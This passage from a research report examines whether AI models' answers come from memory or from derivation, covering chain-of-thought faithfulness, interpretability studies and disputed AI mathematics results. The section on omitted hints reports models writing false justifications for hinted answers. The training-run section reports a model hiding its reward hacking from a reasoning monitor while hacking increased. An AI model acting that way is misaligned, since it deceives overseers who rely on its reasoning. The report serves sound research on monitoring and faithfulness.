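In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for a different sign that a model doesn't need its working, namely that it could have given the same answer before writing the working. They studied two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). The questions all had four options and came from a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

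The researchers tried three ways of predicting each model's final answer from only the first part of its working. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. They also cut the working short and made the model choose an option immediately. In the third method, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and report which option the first model seemed to have settled on, if any, without solving the question itself.

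On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. Forced answering needs no training and showed the same pattern as the probe, so the difference between the benchmarks is probably not just due to the probe having been trained only on MMLU.

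Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply the reader's and the probe's accuracy rose over the course of the working. If the reader's accuracy rises from 10% to 90% while the probe's rises from 80% to 95%, the slopes are 0.80 and 0.15, and the difference is 0.65. The actual differences, averaged over the working, were as follows.

| Model and questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
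|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very clear for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, which has a considerable gap even on the harder questions. These numbers are differences in slope, so 0.417 does not mean that 41.7% of the working was unnecessary. The measure also does not capture a constant lead. If the probe were always 20 points more accurate than the reader, the difference in slope would be 0, even though the probe could still detect the model's answer before the text revealed it.

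Boppana and colleagues call written reasoning "performative" when a model keeps deliberating after it has in effect settled on an answer. When they asked R1 what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had given one option a probability of over 90% from the start.

They also tried stopping R1 as soon as the probe was confident enough, and using the probe's answer. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence cut the text by 68% and kept 97% of the model's original performance. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence cut the text by half and also kept 97%. So even on the harder questions, R1 often wrote much more than it needed to choose an answer.

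### What an early answer proves

If a model can already give its final answer near the start of its written reasoning, it probably didn't need the rest to find the answer, though it may have used the rest to check it. Boppana and colleagues think this happened more on MMLU because its questions mostly require recall. This is plausible for questions about what a term means.

But the model may also have calculated the answer quickly. As Nwadike and colleagues accept, a fixed series of operations doesn't require written steps. When Liu and colleagues changed a number in school word problems, the models seemed to recompute many answers without writing anything. A probe might find such an answer before the model writes any working, even though the model had derived it.

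Suppose, using invented numbers, that the answer is available early 95% of the time if the model recalls it, 80% of the time if it can calculate it quickly, and 10% of the time if it needs a long derivation. An early answer is then 9.5 times as likely with recall as with a long derivation, but only about 1.2 times as likely with recall as with a quick calculation. An early answer is therefore good evidence that the model didn't get it from the written working, but very weak evidence that the model recalled it rather than calculated it quickly.

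The researchers also gave the MMLU questions to smaller models trained to imitate R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. These models' answers were generally harder to predict at the start, and the gap between the probe and the reader was smaller. Since the questions were the same, the gap must depend partly on the model. A larger model may remember more facts, or it may be able to do more calculation before it writes anything. Looking for correct early answers to altered questions could help show which.

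A late answer doesn't prove that the model derived it either. People who can't remember a name sometimes go through the alphabet until a letter brings it back. A model might write down related facts until they lead it to a stored answer. The answer would then become available gradually, as on GPQA-Diamond, even though the model had only been searching its memory.

### Changes of mind

Models often write things like "Wait" or "Let me reconsider" in their reasoning. If this were only a habit, it should appear about as often when a model is confident in its answer as when it isn't. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps where a model corrected itself, had a new insight or questioned what it had written. They then compared responses in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90% with the rest.

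For R1 on MMLU, 215 of 522 responses were in the confident group. They contained about 2 changes of mind per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other responses. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. According to the abstract, changes of mind occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. That wording seems too strong for a twofold difference, but the difference suggests that many of these changes reflected real uncertainty.

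In one example, R1 had to say what Python 3 would do with a command written for Python 2. It first favoured the answer that would be right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered how the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. If R1 had stopped just before that step, it would probably have answered differently, so the written reasoning seems to have affected its final answer.

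The timing was less consistent. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. On GPQA-Diamond, this pattern disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. The results also depended on how many steps the researchers looked ahead. A model that reconsiders many times in a response probably had some uncertainty, but the word "Wait" doesn't reliably show when it changed its answer.

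### Hints that the working leaves out

Knowing when a memory has influenced an answer is harder than putting a hint in the prompt, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) used this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. If a model normally chooses B but chooses C when a hint points to C, a complete account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

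When Claude and R1 used a hint, their written reasoning usually did not mention it. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

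The model wrote this working to fit an answer that something else had already determined. A careful reader could catch it here because the answer is wrong, and no valid argument leads to a wrong answer. If the hint had pointed to the right answer, the model might have written a good argument for it, and the reader would have found nothing wrong.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object that a hint can influence the written steps without the model naming it. According to Exame, they used other measures of faithfulness and found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the mention test counted as faithful. Nwadike and colleagues also cite their finding that models do better when they get more attempts. If each attempt has an independent 25% chance of mentioning the hint, there is a 76% chance that at least one of five will. A mention in one of the five shows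 that the model can mention the hint, but that doesn't help an examiner who has only one attempt to read.

We can't assume that models mention their memories as often as they mention hints. Suppose a model mentions a memory 25% of the time when it recalls an answer, and never when it derives one. Working that doesn't mention a memory then favours derivation by a ratio of only 1/0.75, or 1.33, which raises the probability of derivation from 50% to 57%. Working that does mention a memory is much stronger evidence of recall. For example, GPT-5.2's working on a SWE-bench task showed that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced a parameter. People's accounts of their methods are also incomplete, as the experiments on mental arithmetic showed.

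### Training that changes what a model mentions

Training can also influence whether a model mentions a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking affected the written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut the developers didn't intend, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading.

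*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from a training run in which the penalty had access to the model's reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

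If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, but a reader who judged by the model's written reasoning alone would have thought hacking had become rarer when it had become more common.

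This was one small run, and the exact figures may not apply to other models. But training could presumably have the same effect on whether a model admits to remembering a problem. If graders preferred reasoning that looked original, a model might learn to leave out "I remember this problem" and still use what it remembered.

Google says it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to a passage quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon* on the blog thezvi. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against the model's reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. An outsider would have trouble detecting this from the written reasoning.

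Written reasoning can make a reader less accurate. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of what GPT-6 Astra had done. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's account doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, and that in other tests the reasoning helped readers find problems they would otherwise have missed.

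Many safety researchers still want to keep written reasoning readable. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), by Google DeepMind's safety team, describes a shift in the field from dismissing written reasoning as unfaithful to treating it as a very useful tool. This makes sense for detecting misbehaviour, because a single open admission may be enough. Written reasoning is less helpful for showing that an answer was original, because even working with no mistakes and no admission of recall may come from memory.

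### Valid working from memory

Suppose a model correctly writes out all 111 steps of the Collatz sequence from 27 to 1. These steps prove the answer is right, but we still don't know whether the model calculated them. Mathematicians often use 27 as an example, so the whole sequence has probably appeared in print and online many times, and the model could have recited it from memory.

Stopping the model early might not reveal whether it is recalling a sequence or calculating it. If it remembers the sequence but not the number of steps, it has to write the sequence out and count, so its answer would become available only near the end, just as if it had calculated each number. The model would need the working and rely on it, but the steps would still come from memory.

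Written reasoning can also be partly recalled. Several proofs of First Proof's Problem 2 were valid but took their main ideas, and even some labels, from a published proof. More often, written reasoning probably involves recalling a procedure.

Working that comes after the answer can be as good as working that comes before it. Someone who adds up the first few odd numbers and gets running totals of 1, 4, 9 and 16 may guess that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n², and only then look for a proof. The proof is still a real derivation if they find it themselves, but not if they looked up the formula and copied a proof, although the two written proofs might look identical.

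Invalid working can be more informative than valid working about where an answer came from. If a model makes a mistake at the third step and never corrects it, but still gives the correct answer of 111, its written steps can't have led it to that number. The model may have remembered the answer or calculated it without writing the calculation down.

If the working is valid, an examiner can ask the model to continue under a different rule. For example, after the 50th step from 27, the model could subtract 1 instead of adding 1 whenever the number is odd, and give the next ten numbers. The published sequence would be little help, so the model would have to apply the new rule to get them right.

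## Measuring what happens inside a model

A model's written working may leave out whatever determined its answer, but researchers with access to the model can examine the calculations behind each word. A language model turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which changes the list. Researchers can read these lists, which make up the model's internal activity, and can change one partway through a calculation to see how that affects the answer.

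### Reading and altering

Researchers can read a model's internal activity by training a probe, as *Reasoning Theater* did to predict a model's answer before it had written its working. Another method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. But a value that researchers can read may play no part in the answer, just as a speedometer's needle shows a car's speed but moving it by hand doesn't slow the car.

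Researchers test whether a value inside a model affects its answer by changing that value. In activation patching, they run the model on two questions, copy some of the values from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. They can also switch off part of the model, which they call ablation.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. It studies a small model that goes through six internal steps, without writing any words, before it answers. The model was given three numbers and had to multiply the first two, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50, then do the same with this result and the third number. For 6, 9 and 4, the first calculation gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

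The researchers could read the intermediate value, here 5, at all six steps. They then changed the second number, which made the model's answer wrong, and copied in activity from the correct run. Copying it at the marker just before the first step could restore the right answer every time. At the first step this worked about 80% of the time, and at the third step or later it never worked. Someone who had only read the activity might have thought all six steps mattered equally.

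An alteration that fails to change the answer can also mislead, because the model may have a second copy of the value. When the researchers let the model's answer draw on only one step, any one of the first four was enough to keep most of its accuracy. The third and fourth steps therefore held a usable value, but correcting just one of them probably couldn't outweigh the wrong values elsewhere. An alteration that changes the answer in the expected way is strong evidence that the altered activity matters.

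### A network that changed its method

The most complete explanation of a learned method comes from a network that does only one task. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The sum wraps around as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained the network repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

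The model soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. This late improvement is an example of grokking.

By examining the weights and activity, the researchers worked out the method that the network had learned. It treats each number as an angle, adds the angles, and looks for the answer that matches the total. In more detail:

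1. It turns the numbers a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines these using the rule cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar rule for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right remainder.

One value of k would not separate the answers well. If k is 1, the right answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, scores 1, but 36 and 38 score 0.998. The network therefore uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5, while 36 and 38 each score about −2.

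Nanda and colleagues then tested this explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five waves from its output greatly increased its error. Removing everything except the five waves reduced its error by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful. When they replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons with values calculated from simple formulas of sines and cosines, its accuracy did not change.

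The researchers used the same kind of alteration to find out when the network changed its method. They removed the five waves from the network as it was at earlier stages of training and measured its errors on the training pairs. During the first 1,400 passes, the network still learned those pairs with the waves removed, so it must have been memorizing them. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the waves did more and more damage, which means the network was coming to rely on its general method. The unaltered network's results hardly changed during this time. It still got the training pairs right and the other pairs mostly wrong. From about 9,400 to 14,000 passes, it lost what it had memorized, and its results on the other pairs suddenly improved.

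The network answered the training pairs perfectly both when it had memorized them and when it calculated them, so those answers could not show the change from one to the other. Its answers to unseen pairs showed the change only late, because the memorized answers were still interfering with a general method that had mostly formed. The researchers think the network eventually dropped the memorized answers because training included weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, and the general method needed smaller weights than memorization did. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never learned to answer the unseen pairs.

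The trained network can't be recalling the answer for a pair it hasn't seen. It applies a stored procedure that nobody showed it, since its training data contained only pairs of numbers and their remainders. If anything discovered the procedure, it was the training process, long before the network answered the unseen pair.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a network trained to do this kind of addition with images learns a similar method. But both networks do only one task, which has a neat mathematical structure. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measurements apply only to small networks on that task.

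### From Dallas to Austin

With large models, researchers usually trace one answer at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models at the time, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Because they considered its individual neurons hard to interpret, they built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable concept. They used the copy to diagram which features had led to an answer, then checked the diagram by altering the corresponding activity in the real model.

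In one example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals.

They then replaced the middle step by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features found with a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the question still mentioned Dallas. If it had only remembered that Dallas goes with Austin, activating the California features would probably not have produced the capital of California. This is better evidence of reasoning than a correct answer to a two-hop question, because it shows that the middle step can determine the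 result.

The diagram also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model therefore seems to have reached the same answer by two routes at once, one that combined two facts and one that relied on a simple association. The swap does not show how much each route normally contributes. Even on the route through Texas, both facts came from memory, and the model only had to combine them.

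Altering larger models has produced less complete changes. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128). The models had to answer without writing out their working, but the researchers put a row of meaningless dots between the question and the answer. This raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%, apparently because the model could use the extra positions to calculate.

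The researchers could often read the intermediate values from the activity at the dots. Some questions asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When DeepSeek V3 got these right, both facts appeared, followed by their sum. When it got them wrong, the facts still appeared but the sum did not. The model had apparently recalled the facts but failed to add them, which nobody could have known from the wrong answer alone.

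They also copied the activity at the dots from one question to another that had a different fact but the same number to add. For example, activity from a question about Schubert, who died at 31, should change the answer about Mozart from 128 to 124. With 100 dots, the model gave the other question's answer 13% of the time. More often, that answer moved up among the possible answers, typically from about 96th to 11th, without becoming the model's answer. The activity at the dots affects the answer, but the model must also get information from elsewhere, such as the question itself.

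### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total at about 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model answered 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same estimate and last digit as before. The model probably learned to describe addition from people's explanations but learned to add in some other way during training. Its explanation was correct arithmetic, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt it.

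The features for the last digit act like a memorized table of single-digit sums, but the model also uses them for additions that the text never mentions. For example, scientific citations often give a journal's volume number followed by the year. The year before the first volume of the journal *Polymer* was 1959, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. In a citation of that volume, the feature for adding 6 and 9 helped the model predict 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

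### Steps that appear out of order

The Dallas example suggests that earlier layers find the state and later layers find its capital. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes several studies that found this kind of sequence. Most of the evidence comes from questions that combine only two facts.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested two open-weight models, GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B, on questions that combine up to four facts. They analysed only the questions that a model answered correctly and whose individual facts it also knew. To read the model's internal activity at a layer, they copied it into an unrelated prompt and looked at what the model wrote. They recorded the first layer at which each name appeared in that output. These are the averages for Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers.

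| Facts to combine | First intermediate name appears (layer) | Final answer appears (layer) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The researchers read the intermediate names at the end of the question's subject and the final answers at the end of the whole question. With two facts, the intermediate name appeared before the final answer, as expected. With four, the final answer on average appeared before even the first intermediate name, so the model can't have been finding each name in turn and passing it on to a later layer.

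The researchers suggest that the early layers call up many related facts at once and the later layers select the answer from them. This is plausible. A person asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet*'s author was born may think of London just from the words "Hamlet" and "capital", before thinking of Shakespeare or England.

The order in which values become readable is a poor guide to the order in which a model uses them, and an answer that appears early may have little effect. The researchers found that disturbing GPT-J's early activity at the end of the question harmed its answers more than disturbing its activity at the subject. In Llama3-8B, the more capable model, disturbing the end of the question did much less harm than disturbing the subject. Some information about the answer may therefore have been present early in Llama3-8B, even though its output depended mostly on what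 it computed from the subject. Readings from early layers are also noisy, although the pattern for four facts remained after the researchers filtered out doubtful readings.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that some models get sums right without having memorized them or learned a method. They studied four open-weight models, mainly Llama3-8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68, with no number above 1,000.

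The researchers first replaced the activity of one component at a time with activity from a different problem, such as 21 + 17, to find the components that mattered. They then narrowed these down to single neurons. In each of the middle and later layers, the model could answer correctly with about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the total, when they replaced the activity of the rest with an average.

Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded when a number in the problem fell within a certain range, or when the numbers fitted some other simple pattern. The subtraction 226 − 68 = 158 satisfies several of these rules. Each makes 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer. For each of the four operations, the researchers could match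 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to such rules.

They call this a "bag of heuristics". It can't be a table with one neuron for each sum, because there are about 500,000 sums of two whole numbers that total no more than 1,000. It also isn't the method taught in school, since none of its steps guarantees the right answer. The rules developed gradually from early in training, with no sign of the late switch from memory to a general method seen in the modular addition network.

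This makes it hard to classify each answer as recalled or derived. The model has stored the rules, and each rule covers many sums, including some the model has probably never seen. The model combines the rules anew for each problem, and its answer changes when the numbers do. By this report's definition, that counts as derivation, even though every rule is a remembered pattern and the method may fail for numbers that the rules cover badly.

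The line between a bag of rules and a proper method is also blurred. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining an estimate with a last digit. If the estimate is always within 4 of the true sum, this method would be as reliable as carrying, because only one number within 4 of the estimate has the right last digit. But when the estimate is off by 6, the answer can be off by 10. How often the estimate is close enough matters more than whether we call the method an algorithm, and researchers can measure this by testing more sums.

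### A single direction for reasoning

Tracing answers one at a time is slow, so some researchers have looked for a general measurement that could separate reasoning from memory in any answer. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded a model's activity at the end of many questions. They averaged it over questions that they classified as needing reasoning, and subtracted the average over questions that they classified as needing memory:

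r = average activity for reasoning questions − average activity for memory questions

The result, r, is a list of numbers that defines a direction in the space of possible activity. The further a question's activity lies along r, the more the model is supposed to be reasoning. If the activity consisted of just two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for reasoning and (1, 2) for memory, r would be (4, 0), and only the first number would affect a question's score.

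The researchers had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question in one benchmark required. These ratings agreed well with the scores along r. The rank correlation was 0.84 for Llama3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The researchers also altered the activity. Pushing it towards reasoning raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on this benchmark's reasoning questions from 24.2% to 33.5%, and on the school problems in GSM8K from 49% to 53.1%. Pushing it the other way raised accuracy on the benchmark's memory questions from 41.1% to 48.3%. Most other gains were smaller, and in two cases there was no gain. The researchers chose the strength of the push separately for each task, using other questions.

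Hong and colleagues pushed the models away from reasoning on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, which has the same problems with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell more on the altered problems than on the originals, and a slight push raised it on the originals. The researchers suspect that the models had partly memorized GSM8K. That would explain the difference, but the altered problems also contain larger numbers, so any disturbance might lower accuracy more on them.

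The main difficulty is how the researchers labelled the questions. They put every GSM8K problem in the reasoning group, including any that a model might have memorized, and GPT-4o judged questions only by what they seemed to require. The labels therefore classify questions by type without showing how a model answers them, which is what the direction is supposed to show.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) examined this problem in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. A single direction inside the model sorted 99.75% of them correctly. But a simple program based only on which words appeared in each question sorted 96% correctly. Since mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words, the direction may mostly reflect the subject of the question.

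Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The direction calculated for that version still sorted the questions almost perfectly, but it was an average of about 63 degrees from the original. A direction calculated for one version of a model may therefore be useless for measuring reasoning in the next. Nabi did not alter the model's activity, so the study doesn't show whether either direction affects the model's answers.

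A better test would use questions of the same kind. Researchers could train a model on half of a set of school problems until it had memorized them, then check whether the direction separates that half from the rest. If it does, the direction detects something about memory. If both halves get similar scores, it detects only that they are school problems.

### Sorting weights by how widely the model uses them

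In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) avoided some of this difficulty by starting with text that a model had demonstrably memorized. They gave OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, 64 tokens from a training document and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. They then looked for the weights responsible.

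The method depends on how sensitive the model is to small changes in its weights. If we move the weights of a trained model a small distance d in some direction, its error rises by roughly ½hd². Here h is the curvature of the error in that direction, and a large h means even a small change raises the error a lot.

A direction that the model uses for only one memorized passage may have high curvature for that passage and almost none for other text. If its curvature is 100 for one passage in a thousand and 0 for the rest, the average is 0.1. A direction that the model uses for all kinds of text might have a curvature of 5 for each passage, so its average is 5. Directions that serve a single memory therefore look flat when the researchers average over a lot of text.

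The researchers estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest parts of the weights from some of the layers. The model then recited far less memorized text, even from passages they had not used to develop the method. They also tested the idea on an image classifier they had trained with random labels for 10% of its pictures. The classifier could learn those labels only by memorizing them, so the researchers knew which answers came from memory.

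The removal affected other abilities unevenly. The model became worse at recalling facts but could still find them in a text it was given. Its logical reasoning stayed about the same and in some cases improved. It also became worse at arithmetic, which is a standard example of reasoning.

One explanation is that the model had memorized many of the sums. Merullo and colleagues prefer another explanation, that arithmetic depends on specialized parts of the weights whether or not the model has seen a particular sum. Their explanation fits the narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models. A rule for results between 150 and 180 is useless for most text, so it would look flat on average and the removal would delete it. Arithmetic may also be easier to damage, because an answer that is off by one is wrong.

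The method seems to separate weights the model uses widely from those it uses rarely. The model needs the rarely used weights to recite memorized passages, but it also needs them for some calculations. So if it can no longer answer a question after those weights are removed, we can't conclude that it had remembered the answer.

### How far these methods reach

Most of these studies use short questions with known intermediate steps, because researchers need to know what to look for. Longer problems are harder to follow, even in small models. When Liang and Pan gave their model chains of four or more multiplications, they could usually read only the last one or two of the model's intermediate values.

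The model may not have needed the other intermediate values. Multiplying any whole number by 25 and taking the remainder after dividing by 50 gives 0 if the number is even and 25 if it is odd, so the result depends only on whether the earlier values are even or odd. When the researchers divided by a prime number instead, which removes most such shortcuts, the model became less accurate and its intermediate values became harder to read or disappeared.

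Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they tried, and that the published examples come from these successes. We can't use the examples to estimate how often the model combines facts and how often it relies on direct associations. Even in these examples, each diagram covers only a small part of what the model does.

Researchers need a model's weights for almost all of this work. Anyone can download Llama3-8B, but only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, can trace an answer inside Claude. The mathematicians who graded the First Proof solutions had only the text. Access to the weights would not have helped them much, because each diagram these methods produce explains the choice of a single token, and a proof of several pages contains thousands.

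## Disputed AI discoveries in mathematics and biology

When a company announces that its AI has made a discovery, outsiders usually see only the result and the company's account of how the system reached it. The arguments that follow often confuse whether the result is correct, whether it was already known, and whether the system drew on someone's work. These are separate questions. A new theorem may depend on a borrowed idea, for example, and a system may rediscover an old theorem without having had access to it.

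### Erdős problems that were already solved

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which Bloom's site listed as open only because he didn't know of a solution.

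The answers were correct, but they were other people's, and the model had found them by searching. That was still useful. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Igor Pak of UCLA praises ChatGPT for finding references and connections that Google Scholar can't.

Mathematicians checked later claims more carefully. When a model solved a problem on Bloom's list, people searched for an earlier proof, often with the help of other models. Terence Tao started a public list of AI contributions that separates solutions with no known predecessor from those later found to have one. In January 2026, a Google DeepMind team that had run Gemini on 700 problems marked open reported answers to 13 of them. Eight were already in the literature and five seemed new. The team warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a result from its training data as if it were new.

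A model can prove a known result without copying the proof. GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős Problem 281 in January 2026, and a contributor to the Erdős Problems site then noticed that the result follows from two older theorems, one of which Erdős and Harold Davenport published in 1936. The model used a different argument, so it probably didn't take its proof from those theorems.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a proof. Suppose that 60% of a model's correct answers to "open" problems are already in print, and that a search finds a published proof 80% of the time when there is one. If the search finds nothing, there is still a 23% chance that a published proof exists (0.12 out of 0.52).

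An AI model is much less likely to have retrieved an existing answer when the problem is famous. The planar unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. After an internal OpenAI model tackled it successfully in May 2026, Sayan Ranu of the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi told The Indian Express that there had been no answer to retrieve, because people had looked for such a construction for eighty years without finding one. This is a good argument against a stored answer, but it doesn't establish where the ideas in the construction came from.

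### Ten results in August 2026

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had solved or made progress on ten long-standing problems. The paper was nearly 250 pages long, and OpenAI said the tokens cost $2,000 in total. Its press release originally said there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians who read the paper found that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper citation, and OpenAI changed the wording of the press release.

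One of these results concerns how tightly equal-sized balls can fit together in 1,000 or more dimensions. Astra's proof improved the best known estimate but depended on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016. OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller said this amounted to plagiarism and pointed to research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates to the paper.

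The complaint in this dispute was about the argument. Nobody said that the estimate was wrong or that Miller had already proved it. Astra may well have learned the argument from Miller's paper, since a 2016 paper would have been available for training. But two people working on the same problem can also arrive at the same argument because it is the natural one. The matching labels in one of the First Proof solutions were better evidence of copying, because the mathematics didn't require them. The missing citation is a fault in either case, since anyone publishing a proof is expected to look for earlier work.

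The other result is about groups, which are collections of operations that we can combine and reverse, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as we like. Mathematicians had wondered for 27 years whether every group is sofic, and Astra found one that isn't.

The proof's key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, said the discovery stunned him at first but seemed less new once he examined it as he would a human proof. He thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit the earlier work in their paper but that the publicity had left it out. Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

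Both judgements seem fair. The ingredients were in print for seven years, and nobody published this use of them. If nobody had combined them elsewhere, Astra must have derived the combination, much as Don Swanson derived his suggestion about fish oil from papers nobody had connected.

### Thom's private chats

Thom was not sure whether Astra could have learned the combination from existing material. For months before the announcement, he and a colleague had used ChatGPT to work on closely related mathematics, including extensions of the work with Gábor Kun that Astra's key step built on.

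Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that the mathematician emailed the OpenAI researchers Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck to ask whether his ChatGPT conversations had entered the training data, and whether the system could access them while working on the proof. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* gives Sellke's complete answer: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

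Thom argues that this dealt only with direct access, not training. He later called it unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. The sentence is certainly unclear, because "that" could refer to either or both of the things he had asked about.

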